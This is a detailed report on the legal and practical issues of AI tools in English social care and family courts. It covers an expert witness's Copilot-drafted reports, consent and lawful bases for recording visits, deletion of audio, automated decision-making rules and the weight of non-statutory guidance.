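Cornwall Council had applied for care orders for three children. The court had already found that the parents had subjected the two older children and another sibling to extensive physical abuse over a considerable period. The mother had returned to her country of origin, and the father, who was likely to face deportation, wanted relatives there to bring the children up. The independent social worker therefore wrote five assessments of the parents and relatives, including updates to earlier reports. Courts accept the delay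 and expense of such an expert because they usually give the expert's conclusions considerable weight compared with those of the council's own social workers.

She did not mention AI in her first report. In the second, in reply to questions, she explained that she had used Microsoft Copilot to organise material and help with drafting, but not for her professional analysis. She said she had reviewed everything and took full responsibility for it. Two later reports contained comments from Copilot. In the witness box she said that Copilot had generated the whole of one report from her notes, though she maintained that the opinions in it were hers.

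Judge Flexman, sitting as a High Court judge in Truro, started from the rules for experts in family cases. An expert must identify anyone else who carried out an examination or interview used in the report, and must sign a statement that the report gives her true and complete professional opinions. The rules were not written with AI in mind, but their purpose is a clear line of accountability. The judge thought that using AI could be comparable to involving a third party, depending on how the expert used it.

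The judge also drew on the Academy of Experts' guidance. The Academy classes checking grammar and summarising information as low-risk uses, which an expert may not need to disclose. It classes generating the substance of a report as high-risk, and suggests that the expert tell the instructing solicitors before doing it. The judge accepted that there was a sliding scale from acceptable to unacceptable use, and that help with presentation can be difficult to tell apart from authorship by AI. He treated the expert's uses of Copilot as follows:

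| What the expert did | How the judge treated it |
|---|---|
| Transcribed conversations in a closed system | No significant issue |
| Corrected spelling and grammar | Low risk and within acceptable practice |
| Generated a whole report from her own notes | Higher risk, and it reduced the weight of the report |
| Filed two reports with Copilot's comments in them | Evidence of inadequate human oversight |

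The generated report troubled him because Copilot had produced the analysis, subheadings, layout and development of the argument. Having heard the expert speak, he also found its tone and language markedly different from hers. This left a significant gap between the document she had filed and her own voice and opinion. In her favour, the source material was hers, and she had not asked Copilot to write a report unaided.

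The judge also found that her written and oral evidence lacked rigour and clarity of thought. For both reasons together, he could not place significant weight on it. A court then has less evidence for deciding whether relatives abroad could care for the children, so some of the harm from poor checking falls on a family that had no say in how the expert wrote her reports.

The expert had given the usual assurance that she had reviewed the text and took responsibility for it. This made her answerable for the reports but didn't ensure that they were reliable. An independent social worker normally has no employer to choose the tool, train her or check a sample of her drafts, so her own review was the only safeguard.

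### How far the judgment reaches

A decision about how much weight one witness deserves does not bind other courts. It is also impossible to know what the judge would have done if the AI use had been the only problem, because the reports had other faults, and it was unclear whether these came from Copilot or from the expert's original notes. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer nevertheless expects other courts to take a similar approach.

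The judgment concerns an outside expert and applies the rules for experts. Council social workers write most of the evidence in care cases, and The Transparency Project noted that the judge mentioned no difficulty with the reports from Cornwall's own staff. He also did not have to consider the ordinary AI transcription tools that councils buy, which do two of the things in the table. They transcribe conversations, which the judge found acceptable, and they draft assessments from the transcripts, which is uncomfortably close to generating a report from notes. A council could therefore quote the judgment for or against using such a tool.

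The scale may also understate the risk of some tasks it rates as low-risk. A transcript that turns "can't" into "can" does more harm than a badly worded subheading. Rickman's comparison of summaries for men and women showed that summarising, which the Academy classes as low-risk, can change how serious a person's needs appear.

The judge described Copilot as "a closed secure AI tool" with no risk of publication. Social Work England listed Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude among the publicly available tools into which practitioners had put personal information. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Microsoft sells some versions of Copilot to organisations and offers others to the public. The judge's remark therefore does not necessarily cover the version a social worker uses.

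In *Abbott v MOD*, also in 2026, the High Court gave no weight to expert evidence based on the output of an AI tool, because it was impossible to understand how the tool had reached its results. In the Cornwall case, by contrast, the judge could read the expert's reports but couldn't be confident that the reasoning was hers. A council that wants a court to give weight to its evidence should be able to explain both what the tool did and what the social worker thought.

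### New rules for witnesses, but only in the civil courts

The Civil Justice Council issued its final report on AI in court documents on 29 October 2026, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026). The report's 15 recommendations cover civil proceedings, such as contract and injury claims, but not care cases in the family courts. They are not yet in force, and the committee that writes the civil procedure rules will consider them.

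The report treats witnesses of fact, who describe what they saw or did, more strictly than experts. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reported that a witness of fact would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substantive content of the statement. This is meant to keep the evidence in the witness's own words. An expert could use AI for substantive content but would have to declare it and give enough information for others to test the evidence. Lawyers would not have to declare AI use in their written arguments, because they are already professionally responsible for them.

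"Influence" here is broad enough to include a tool that affects the selection, analysis, development or evaluation of the content without writing any of it. Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026) warned that this broad meaning could cover sensible uses such as analysing interview transcripts or putting evidence in chronological order.

Social workers do both when they prepare for court. If the family courts adopted the same declaration, a social worker whose tool had selected the contents of her statement could not honestly sign the declaration. It's less clear what would happen if she wrote the statement herself from case notes that AI had drafted months earlier. She might not know which notes those were, since colleagues write many of the notes in a long file. Kennedys' *AI and the expectations for expert witnesses* advises experts to consider whether members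 of their team have used AI. A council could make that easier for social workers to check by marking every AI-assisted note in the case record.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who co-chaired the working group behind the report, told expert witnesses to start disclosing their AI use now rather than wait for new rules, or risk searching questions in cross-examination (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*). She said that AI had not changed their duties of independence, objectivity, transparency and competence. The main risk she saw was the loss of independent judgement, or "the outsourcing of your opinions to an AI agent". Smith's advice is sound for social workers too, if only because the Cornwall expert's limited account of her AI use looked much worse once Copilot's comments were found in her later reports.

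### When the recording no longer exists

Disclosure won't settle a dispute about what someone said. If a parent tells the court "I didn't say that", the best evidence is the recording, and some AI transcription tools delete it within 30 days by default. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) quotes Ellen Lefley, deputy legal director of the law reform charity JUSTICE, calling this "potentially a fatal flaw". Care cases are supposed to finish within 26 weeks of the application, so a recording of an early visit could be deleted months before the final hearing.

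In Lefley's example, an AI draft wrongly records suicidal thoughts, and the council relies on it to show that a child is at risk. In the real case that the Ada Lovelace Institute described, the social worker removed the passage. If she had missed it, the court would have had little way to tell that it was a hallucination. Lefley also warned that a parent who did say something damaging could blame the AI, knowing that nobody can play the conversation back.

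Deleting the audio of a visit leaves a family court worse off than it was before AI, even though most visits then were not recorded either. Courts have always had to choose between a parent's memory and a social worker's notes, but a social worker who wrote her own note could tell the judge that the words came from her memory of the visit. If AI drafted the note, she can say only that she read it and saw nothing wrong.

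Keeping everything has problems too, since the recordings contain hours of intimate conversation and take up storage. JUSTICE wants judges, social workers, regulators and people who have been through care proceedings to agree a standard that takes account of these problems. The police and the Crown Prosecution Service already stress the importance of keeping the original audio when they use AI transcription in criminal cases.

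Lefley thought it unrealistic to expect suppliers to change the design themselves. According to ExChange Wales' *Delegated By Default?*, Natalie Byrom raised a similar but broader concern in a report for the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory, arguing that courts and government increasingly rely on private technology providers by default. A 30-day deletion period that nobody in the family courts chose would be a good example. The council is best placed to change that period, because neither the social worker nor the judge has a contract with the supplier.

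## What must people be told, and can they refuse?

In practice, most people can refuse to be recorded, but they usually can't stop the council from keeping a record of what they said. A council needs a legal reason to record a family before it can decide when to delete the recording. Data protection is one of the four principles of the November guidance, but the duties come from the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) and the Data Protection Act 2018.

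### The duties that come with a recording

The law distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. When Mr Hall's social worker records his Care Act assessment, the council is the controller and the software supplier is normally its processor. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* warns that a supplier that makes some of the decisions about why and how to use the data may become a joint controller, sharing responsibility for obeying the law. A working group that included the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, reviewed the guidance.

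The council also needs a lawful basis, one of a short list of permitted reasons for using personal data. The two that matter most here are consent and "public task", which covers work the law assigns to a public body. Mr Hall's trouble on the stairs and Julie's exhaustion are health information, one of the "special categories" of data that also include ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. The council must meet an extra condition to use special category data, such as providing health or social care, or safeguarding people at risk. An argument between parents is not special category data in itself, but an allegation of assault falls under a separate rule on criminal offences. One home visit can easily produce all of these kinds of information. Councils have to work out which rules apply for each purpose, and the template *Privacy notice suggested text for children in need or looked after*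 has blanks for them to fill in.

People are entitled to know who is using their information, why, for how long and on what lawful basis, and who else will receive it. Councils publish this in privacy notices on their websites. Mr Hall is unlikely to look one up before a visit. NHS England also wants staff to tell people at the start of the session. In its suggested script, staff explain that the tool records and takes notes, the professional checks them, the tool makes no decisions about care, and the recording will be deleted after the check. NHS England expects that staff may eventually not need to repeat this to people who know the tool. That seems reasonable for a patient who sees the same GP every month, but much less so for a family meeting a social worker for the first time.

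Before any recording begins, the council will almost certainly need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written assessment of the risks to people's data. NHS England considers one "highly likely" to be a legal requirement, because these tools usually process sensitive data on a large scale and the public does not yet understand them well. The council has to explain in the DPIA why the recording is necessary and proportionate, and how it will reduce the risks. The DPIA is also the place to decide what staff should do when someone refuses to be recorded.

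### Consent to what?

English councils use the same product, Magic Notes, on different lawful bases. Croydon, Lambeth and Buckinghamshire ask for consent (Croydon Council's *Privacy notices*; Lambeth Council's *Magic Notes privacy notice*; Buckinghamshire Council's *Privacy and Magic Notes*). Redcar and Cleveland, Swindon and Bradford rely on public task (Redcar and Cleveland Borough Council's *Magic Notes Privacy Notice*; Swindon Borough Council's *Privacy Notices*; Bradford Council's *Privacy Notice*). East Sussex says AI tools only support its existing work in children's services, so they do not change its lawful basis, which is mainly public task (East Sussex County Council's *What is the legal basis for processing your information?*).

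Consent is a weak legal basis for a council, although it sounds more respectful. Under the UK GDPR, people must give it freely and be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Someone who depends on the council for help with washing, or who is afraid of losing their children, may not feel free to say no. A council also cannot abandon an enquiry into suspected harm because a parent has withdrawn consent, so even Croydon and Lambeth use public task as the basis for their ordinary records.

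Public task has a weakness too, because it covers only what is necessary for the task. A recording isn't necessary if the council could reasonably do the same job less intrusively. Social workers wrote assessments without recordings for decades, and Croydon itself calls the recording "optional". A council would have to justify the intrusion by arguing that recording produces better records or frees enough time to spend with people. The evidence for both is thin, so this is harder to argue than some of these notices imply.

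Whichever basis the council chooses, asking someone's permission to record is a separate question. NHS England relies on public task and the health and care condition, so it doesn't require explicit consent. But staff also owe people a duty of confidentiality under common law. To meet that duty, NHS England relies on implied consent, meaning that a person who knows about the tool and carries on talking is taken to have accepted it. If the person says no, staff can't use the tool. The UK GDPR's right to object is weaker, because a controller can override it on "compelling legitimate grounds".

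Nottingham City Council explains that people can't object to the processing its legal duties depend on. They can object at the start of a meeting to being recorded, and staff will then take notes by hand.

For the person in the room, the choice of lawful basis may make almost no difference:

| | Croydon | Lambeth | Redcar and Cleveland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis for recording | Consent | Consent | Public task |
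| Someone objects at the start | No recording | No recording | No recording |
| Someone objects partway through | Recording stops, but the council uses what it has | Same | Same |
| Time kept in Magic Notes | 30 days | 30 days | Up to 70 days |

The third row is odd for Croydon and Lambeth because neither council's notice gives another basis for using the first half of the recording after the person withdraws consent. They need one if consent was their only basis for recording. All three councils say the meeting would otherwise have been ineffective, so the wording may come from a shared template. That isn't a strong reason, because the social worker was there and can write down what she heard.

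### An adult who says no

If Mr Hall doesn't want to be recorded on a phone, his social worker puts it away and takes notes, and the council must still assess him. The Care Act also lets most adults refuse the assessment itself, but that is a separate decision. His social worker should explain this, because if he thinks he must accept both or neither, he may agree to be recorded just to get help on the stairs.

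People can be worse off if they refuse. Nottinghamshire County Council warns that manual notes may mean a longer wait, and NHS England tells staff to explain how an objection might affect someone's care, for example by leaving less time to talk. If the warning is true, people ought to hear it, but it also puts pressure on them to agree. This is a particular problem for a council that relies on consent, since consent is hardly free if refusing it brings a penalty. An extra two or three hours of typing shouldn't delay anyone's care by weeks.

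Julie can also refuse, because in Croydon an objection from anyone at the meeting prevents the recording. This is sensible, since her broken sleep is her own health information, not her father's.

Mr Hall's refusal may protect him less than he expects. Croydon also uses Magic Notes to summarise large amounts of existing material, and it does not ask for consent to do this because nobody is being recorded. Croydon could therefore later use it to summarise the notes his social worker took by hand. Croydon's legal reasoning is defensible, but a person who objects to AI rather than to being recorded would want to know that their notes could be used this way.

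### An adult who may be unable to decide

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, staff must start by assuming that an adult can make their own decisions. They have to consider each decision separately, asking whether the person can understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, weigh it up and communicate a choice. Deciding whether to be recorded is much simpler than deciding whether to move into a care home, so a woman with dementia who can't decide where to live may still be able to decide that she doesn't want to be recorded.

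If she can't decide even that, NHS England asks staff to find out whether anyone has legal authority to decide for her, and whether she has ever objected to this sort of technology. Marriage alone doesn't give her husband that authority. If nobody has it and she has never objected, staff must act in her best interests. Saving the social worker an hour is in the woman's interests only if she benefits from it. If the phone on the table frightens her, staff shouldn't record.

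A council that relies on consent has a problem when a person can't make the decision, because that person can't give valid consent. A council that relies on public task instead avoids this problem. Croydon promises to ask for explicit consent before recording any conversation, but its notice doesn't explain what staff do when someone can't give it.

Asking for agreement to record is even harder when the visit is a capacity assessment, as some of the recorded meetings in Swindon's pilot were. The social worker has to decide whether to start recording before she knows whether the person can agree to it. The evidence is also often in how someone answers, such as pausing for a long time or asking the same question three times. A summary that leaves these out could make the person seem more capable than they were, so the social worker needs her own notes of them even if the recording is lawful.

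### A parent who is afraid to refuse

In a section 47 enquiry, a mother can't stop the council from collecting information about her children. In Lambeth she can refuse to be recorded, and the social worker will take notes instead. But the social worker's report may help decide whether her children stay at home, so her agreement to be recorded is poor evidence that she is willing.

Lambeth's notice is unlikely to reassure her. Just after explaining that she may refuse, the council warns that its services will be less effective if people do not provide their data. The council probably means information in general, but a frightened parent could read the warning as a threat about the recording. None of the three notices in the table includes a promise that a refusal won't count against anyone.

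A mother's refusal to be recorded shouldn't count against her, because she cooperates with the enquiry by answering questions, and she can do that without a microphone. The social worker should tell her this before asking to record, and should be careful when writing up a refusal. "Mother preferred written notes" is just as accurate as "Mother refused to be recorded", which would look like obstruction to a judge reading the file a year later.

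NHS England's approach also fits this case less well than it fits Mr Hall's. NHS England wrote its advice for individual care, where patients can reasonably expect notes to serve their own treatment. A parent under investigation cannot expect this, so a council would be unwise to treat her silence as implied consent. Some parents will still want the recording, because it could later prove what they said.

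Children have their own data rights. The Mental Capacity Act covers most decisions by people aged 16 and over. For a younger child, the social worker has to judge whether the child understands enough to decide. Parents usually speak for small children, but in an enquiry the parent may be the person suspected of harm, and might refuse so that the child's words aren't recorded. The social worker therefore needs to explain to the child in simple words what the phone is doing, and to put it away if the child goes quiet.

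### What happens to the audio, and can the supplier train on it?

Data protection law requires the council to keep personal data for no longer than it needs to, but sets no 30-day limit. NHS England accepts that staff could delete the audio and transcript once a professional has approved the summary, unless the organisation needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. That may suit a GP's surgery, but in a care case even Redcar and Cleveland's 70 days could run out long before the final hearing.

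Nottinghamshire County Council deletes the data in Magic Notes within 40 days. Each of these councils keeps the case note made from the recording for much longer.

A person who acts quickly can stop the council from deleting a recording. The right to see one's own data covers recordings, transcripts and finished notes, although the council may hold back parts about other people. NHS England tells organisations to pause deletion as soon as they receive such a request. Someone who disputes the accuracy of a note can also ask the council to restrict the data, and the council must not use or delete the recording while it considers this. A parent who reads a false sentence in a draft report three weeks after the visit can therefore still prevent the recording from being deleted, provided someone has told her about these rights.

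A supplier that trains its own models on families' conversations to improve its product is using the data for its own purposes, which a processor may not do. The supplier would need its own lawful basis, and the council would need one for sharing the data. NHS England tells organisations to make sure that suppliers use the information only for the individual's care.

Other companies may also handle the data. Croydon and Lambeth tell people that an OpenAI model writes the summaries, and Croydon's runs on Microsoft's Azure service. The restrictions in the contract therefore have to bind those companies too. None of the three notices in the table mentions training, though a sentence ruling it out would be easy to add, provided it was true.

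### What councils were still unsure about in August

Council staff were asking many of the same questions in the summer of 2026. Lacey collected them for the Social Care Institute for Excellence in four discussions with technology suppliers, two with partner organisations in the sector, and an "AI Practice Surgery" on 5 August. Fifty-four people from councils and a range of adult social care roles attended the surgery.

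Lacey describes the report as an emerging intelligence briefing, not formal research. It names no councils or suppliers, leaves out anything off the record or commercially sensitive, and doesn't record how many people held each view. Consent was the most prominent theme, but the organisers had made it the subject of the surgery. The report covers only adults' services, and Lacey did not set out to consult the people who use them.

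Contributors doubted that consent means much when people are vulnerable, rely on the council and aren't sure what the AI is doing. Councils were taking different approaches to consent, transparency and lawful basis. They wanted to know when to ask for explicit consent, when to rely on public task or a statutory duty, and how to explain AI without misleading people or giving them too much technical detail.

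They had not settled whether staff should use these tools at all in capacity assessments, best interests decisions, safeguarding, or decisions that deprive someone of their liberty, such as keeping them in a care home they are not free to leave. They also asked what staff should do when a person can neither agree nor object.

Their concern about inference went beyond data protection. Some tools may interpret what they record as well as transcribe it, making it unclear what the person said, what the AI inferred and what the practitioner concluded. The draft that turned Julie's remark about a pan into a decline in Mr Hall's memory would be an example. Contributors asked how a record should show where AI had helped. NHS England suggests a line at the end of the document, which is useful but doesn't show which sentences need checking.

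Lacey's list of ten issues also includes these:

- Governance and legal advice were falling behind the speed of adoption, and in-house lawyers were looking for answers themselves.
- Students and newly qualified staff might use AI before they had learned to record and analyse for themselves.
- Nearly everyone supported human oversight, but nobody had defined what it meant in a busy team.
- Sensors in people's homes raised questions about surveillance, and contributors wanted clearer advice on cameras that relatives install.
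- Adopting a tool successfully depended on leadership, training and staff confidence as well as on buying it.
- Time savings were easier to show than effects on wellbeing or fairness, and councils had only inconsistent ways to share what they learned.

Contributors did not want to ban AI, partly because they expected staff would then use it unofficially. But they worried that pressure to save money would push councils into using it before working through the legal and ethical questions. They wanted national guidance sooner, even if provisional. The suppliers advised councils to start from the outcome they want rather than a particular product. This is good advice, though it also gives suppliers more freedom over what to sell.

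### When does a draft become a decision?

Inference matters more if it starts to determine what help a person gets. *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) reports that the law on decisions made by software alone changed on 5 February 2026, when reforms in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* took effect. The ICO describes the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026). Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

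Councils gain little of this new freedom in social care, because a stricter rule still applies to any significant decision that relies even partly on special category data. This includes health information, which decisions about care nearly always use. The council would need the person's explicit consent for all the data used. Without that consent, the decision must be either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and in both cases it must also meet a test of substantial public interest. The health and social care condition that councils cite for everyday records is not enough.

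Both sets of rules apply only when a decision is significant and has no "meaningful human involvement". Refusing someone a public service is significant. The ICO set out what it counts as meaningful on 31 March 2026 in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making). The reviewer should:

- assess the decision early enough to affect the outcome;
- be able to influence it;
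- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take account of the data behind it.

This has to happen for every decision, so spot checks are not enough. The organisation should also record how the person was involved. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is a consultation draft that the ICO will use to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

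A tool that only drafts text should fall outside these rules, as NHS England concludes, because it does not decide anything about a person's care. In Mr Hall's case, the software writes the text and the council's staff decide whether he is eligible. But NHS England defines an automated decision as one without *any* human involvement, while the Act's test is whether that involvement was meaningful. Suppose the council's template had a heading for eligibility, the model filled it in, the social worker pasted it across and a manager approved it unread. Neither the social worker nor the manager would have made the decision, even though both handled it. The council can avoid this by keeping conclusions out of the template.

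A tool that recommends care comes much closer to making the decision itself. Suppose it compares Mr Hall's assessment with his support plan and suggests two visits a day. A practitioner is meaningfully involved if she has read the assessment, understands how the tool works and can choose three visits instead, but not if she accepts 40 suggestions in an afternoon. She also needs real authority to depart from the suggestion. If she must write a page of justification to reject it, and nothing to accept it, she has less discretion in practice than the council's policy allows.

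The people a tool doesn't flag may be at greater risk. If a council runs 500 support plans through software that looks for gaps, and staff examine the 60 it flags, nobody looks at the other 440, whose support stays as it was. Whether leaving their support unchanged is a decision is debatable, but the ICO uses the word broadly, for a conclusion that may influence what an organisation does. If these are decisions, checking 20 of the 440 would not be enough. In its draft impact assessment for the guidance, the ICO (2026) pointed to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

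### What do people who use services want?

There is little evidence on this. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute did not interview families, and that the councils it studied did not focus their own evaluations on how the tools affect people who draw on care.

The most useful study is an experiment from the University of York, reported in slides published by CELCIS. The researchers randomly gave 1,127 carers one of three accounts of how a social worker made notes about someone called Alex. In the first, the social worker took notes by hand. In the second, Magic Notes wrote a summary and the social worker checked it. In the third, Magic Notes wrote a summary and nobody checked it. The researchers measured how far the carers agreed with nine statements, including whether Alex could express themselves,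 had enough control and was treated as a person.

The answers differed significantly on all nine. The carers were fairly content with the AI notes if a human checked them, and strongly disliked the unchecked version, especially in social care. This is good evidence that the check matters to people, because each carer was randomly assigned one of the accounts. It is weaker evidence about real visits, because the carers were judging a story about someone else, in which the check was certain to have taken place. Real checks are sometimes cursory, and the experiment can't show what the carers would have thought of cursory ones.

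People who use services have also helped to write principles for AI. Think Local Act Personal's *Principles and priorities for the responsible use of Generative AI* (2025) introduces "Better choice, more control?", a report that unpaid carers and people who draw on care helped to produce. They wanted AI to support care that lets people live their own way, and identified areas where government and regulators needed to act urgently. People who volunteer for such work probably know more about AI than most, but anyone who is recorded without being properly asked also loses choice and control.

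Councils could easily learn more by counting how many people refuse. Staff already have to switch to manual notes when someone objects, so they know when it happens, but none of the pilot results described earlier includes a refusal rate. If a team records hundreds of visits a year without a refusal, that may be because its clients trust the staff, but the manager should still find out how staff are asking.

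## Does anyone have to follow the guidance?

No law obliges councils to follow the November guidance, which the Department for Education labels "non-statutory", though they do have to obey data protection law. Ignoring the guidance would still be unwise, because judges have ruled against public bodies that departed from non-statutory guidance without a good reason, and other laws already require much of what careful use of AI involves.

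### Guidance that councils must follow

A minister issues statutory guidance under a power in an Act of Parliament, and the Act tells certain organisations to follow it or take it into account. For adults' social care, section 78 of the Care Act 2014 provides that a council "must act under the general guidance of the Secretary of State". The main document is the *Care and support statutory guidance*, which covers councils' Care Act work from assessments to the failure of a care provider. Section 7 of the Local Authority Social Services Act 1970 does the same for councils' other social services, including their work under the Children Act 1989, as LAG's *Statutory basis of adult social care guidance* explains. (LAG, the Legal Action Group, is a charity that publishes law books.)

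In the 1990s, a judge explained what it means to "act under" guidance in *R v Islington LBC ex parte Rixon*. The *Care Act 2014 Explanatory Notes* quote the passage, which allows a council to deviate from the guidance if it has a good reason, but "without freedom to take a substantially different course". In a later case against Pembrokeshire, the court added that a bigger departure needs a more compelling justification, according to LAG's *Guidance*, a digest of judgments.

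In another case in the digest, North Yorkshire lost because its assessment did not take account of the person's preferences, contrary to the statutory guidance. Mr Hall could make the same complaint if his assessment left out his wish not to have strangers wash him. Blaming a language model for the omission would not help the council.

For children, the best-known statutory guidance is *Working together to safeguard children*, which covers how organisations should protect them. The government says, "You must follow it unless there's a good reason not to." It applies to every organisation with functions relating to children, and to all schools and childcare settings. The current edition dates from 18 March 2026, according to ESCB's *Working Together to Safeguard Children 2026* (2026), a notice from Essex's safeguarding board.

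### What non-statutory guidance can do in court

A person who thinks a council has acted unlawfully can ask the High Court for a judicial review. The judge can cancel the decision and make the council decide again, but does not decide what care the person should get.

Under *Rixon*, a council also acts unlawfully if it fails to take non-statutory guidance into account, so it has to consider the November guidance even if it then decides not to follow it. In a 2014 case about Torbay, the court held that simply disagreeing with non-statutory guidance was not a good enough reason to depart from it.

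The fullest discussion is in *Ali v Newham* (2012), a case about tactile paving, the raised surface that helps blind people find a crossing. The Department for Transport had written guidance on it with help from Guide Dogs for the Blind and the RNIB. Newham council had not followed the guidance, and the court held that a council needed cogent reasons to depart from it. The judge was wary of turning advice into mandatory rules, and said that the weight of any guidance depends on who wrote it, how thoroughly they worked, whether they weighed the interests of the people affected, how important its policy aim is, and how it is worded.

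By that test, it helps the November guidance that two government departments wrote it and that its aim, safe and consistent use of AI in child protection, is important. But it has weaknesses too. Two leading charities for blind people had endorsed the paving guidance, while the Department of Health and Social Care, when it launched the AI guidance, named no organisation outside government that had endorsed it. The departments also describe the document as a foundation, and a judge would find it harder to hold a council to a general principle than to a precise instruction.

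In *When is guidance ‘statutory’ and does it matter?*, Norman, a solicitor and social worker, drew on the paving case to argue that professionals should stop asking whether guidance is statutory and ask whether it is binding, because a court may hold them to authoritative, expert advice. That goes slightly further than the judgment, which left councils free to depart from the guidance for cogent reasons. But it is a useful warning to a council that might not read the November guidance. A council that considers a recommendation, rejects it and records why is in a much better position.

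### Complaints, contracts and discipline

Few people will seek judicial review in the High Court over a case note, because it is expensive and they usually have to start within three months, when they may not have seen their file yet. Complaining to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman is much easier. The Ombudsman can use national guidance as a measure of good practice when deciding whether a council was at fault. If it finds fault, it can recommend an apology, a payment or a new assessment, but it can't force the council to comply.

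A council can make the November guidance binding on other organisations, such as home care agencies, by putting it in their contracts. Broad principles are hard to enforce this way, so the council would do better to include specific requirements, such as a named person who approves each tool.

Employers can do much the same with staff policies. Islington Council, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* (2026), tells staff to take account of any local policy on AI and to ask their manager if in doubt. A practitioner who breaks such a policy could face disciplinary action, whatever the status of the national guidance. The council also refers staff to the standards of Social Work England and the Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC), which regulates occupational therapists. The HCPC has no guidance specific to AI, but its standards on confidentiality and record-keeping still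 apply.

### Duties that apply whatever the guidance recommends

The main legal duties are older than the tools, and a council or provider can breach them with or without AI:

| Duty | Who has it | How careless use of AI could breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Promote an adult's wellbeing and involve them in their assessment (Care Act 2014) | Councils | The draft leaves out what the person wants |
| Make enquiries when a child may be suffering significant harm (Children Act 1989) | Councils | Staff rely on a search that missed an earlier warning |
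| Presume that an adult can make a decision unless shown otherwise (Mental Capacity Act 2005) | Councils, providers and their staff | The draft treats a diagnosis of dementia as proof that the person can't decide |
| Respect private and family life (Human Rights Act 1998) | Public bodies | Staff record intimate conversations without a good reason |
| Handle personal information lawfully (data protection law) | Councils and providers | Staff paste a family's details into an unapproved chatbot |
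| Provide safe care, with consent and good governance (care regulations) | Care providers | A home follows an AI care plan that nobody checked |
| Consider equality when making decisions (Equality Act 2010) | Public bodies | The council buys a tool without asking who it works badly for |

Some of these duties are more detailed than the table suggests. LAG explains that, under the Care Act, a council must assess an adult's needs as if no carer were helping, and may take the carer's help into account only later, when it plans the support. An AI summary could easily fail to keep the two separate. If the draft of Mr Hall's assessment recorded that he manages at night because Julie gets up to him, and the council concluded that he had no needs at night, it would have made a legal error as well as a factual one.

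The Act also lists factors a council must consider when making any decision about an adult, according to the official notes on the *General responsibilities of local authorities*. One is the need to avoid unjustified assumptions based on the person's age, appearance, condition or behaviour. Rickman's comparison of summaries for men and women showed how a language model might introduce such an assumption without anyone noticing.

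### The public sector equality duty

Section 149 of the Equality Act requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The protected characteristics include age, disability, race and sex. Race includes ethnic and national origins, so a tool that mishears Polish or Nigerian speakers raises the same issue as one that works badly for disabled people, even though accent is not itself a protected characteristic.

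Suppose a council tests a transcription tool and finds that it gets three words in every 100 wrong for most people, but 15 for people whose speech has changed after a stroke. The average error rate might still look excellent, because few people in the trial had had a stroke. These figures are invented, but Kingston did find that Magic Notes produced inaccurate transcripts for people with limited speech.

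The duty allows the council to buy the tool, but before deciding, the council must think seriously about what those errors would do to people who have had strokes. The council might tell staff to take notes by hand for these people, or allow extra time for checking. If it looked only at the average, it would probably breach the duty even if no one had yet been harmed. Disabled people have a separate right to reasonable adjustments.

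The Court of Appeal applied the equality duty to software in 2020, in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*. The force had used facial recognition in public without doing enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept some details secret for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not excuse the force. Councils that buy transcription tools are in a similar position, since suppliers publish little about accuracy for different groups. A council that can't get the figures from its supplier should test the tool itself.

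### What the inspectors check

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects care homes and home care agencies, and can take enforcement action against those that break its regulations. In May 2026 CQC updated its expectations on AI. It does not approve particular tools. It expects providers to keep monitoring AI output, to give people appropriate information about AI's role in their care, and to offer a non-digital alternative to anyone who needs one. It also expects tools to give accurate results for different groups of people, which is close to what the equality duty requires of councils.

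These expectations matter more to a care home than the November guidance does, because CQC links them to regulations that it can enforce. CQC does not treat AI as good or bad in itself, and using AI "does not predict a specific rating". CQC is still working out how AI should affect the way it registers and assesses providers, and has said only that it may write guidance for particular types of service.

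CQC also assesses how councils carry out their Care Act duties, but it wrote its AI principles for providers. Some councils will also go without a full assessment for a while because the government is replacing some councils with new ones. CQC (2026) said in November that it will not usually carry out a full assessment in the year before a new council takes over, and probably won't in the six months afterwards. That could leave an 18-month gap, just when staff are likely to be changing computer systems. CQC can still carry out narrower assessments and will respond if it learns of a risk.

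Ofsted inspects councils' children's services, along with children's homes and fostering agencies. It updated its framework for inspecting councils in March 2026. The changes that Wokingham Borough Council (2026) reported include more attention to family networks and to how agencies work together, and the end of the single headline judgement, none of which is about AI.

Ofsted supports AI that improves children's education and care, according to a summary on the SCTP website, and this general position covers social care providers as well as schools. Ofsted also acknowledges that AI brings risks, and uses it to help decide what kind of inspection a good school should have. It has written guidance on how inspectors look at AI, which the Department for Education (2023) mentioned in an August 2025 update to a policy paper. That paper is about AI in education, so it is little help to a council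 that wants to know what an inspector will ask about its social workers' transcription tool.

Neither inspectorate appears to have announced that it will assess anyone against the November guidance. Inspectors can still criticise a false or muddled record, however it was produced. But they may not recognise one, because they read a sample of files and have no recordings to compare them with. Better-written records could also make a service look safer than it is. Inspectors would learn more by asking how the council checks AI drafts and how many errors it finds.

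### Do councils have to publish which AI tools they use?

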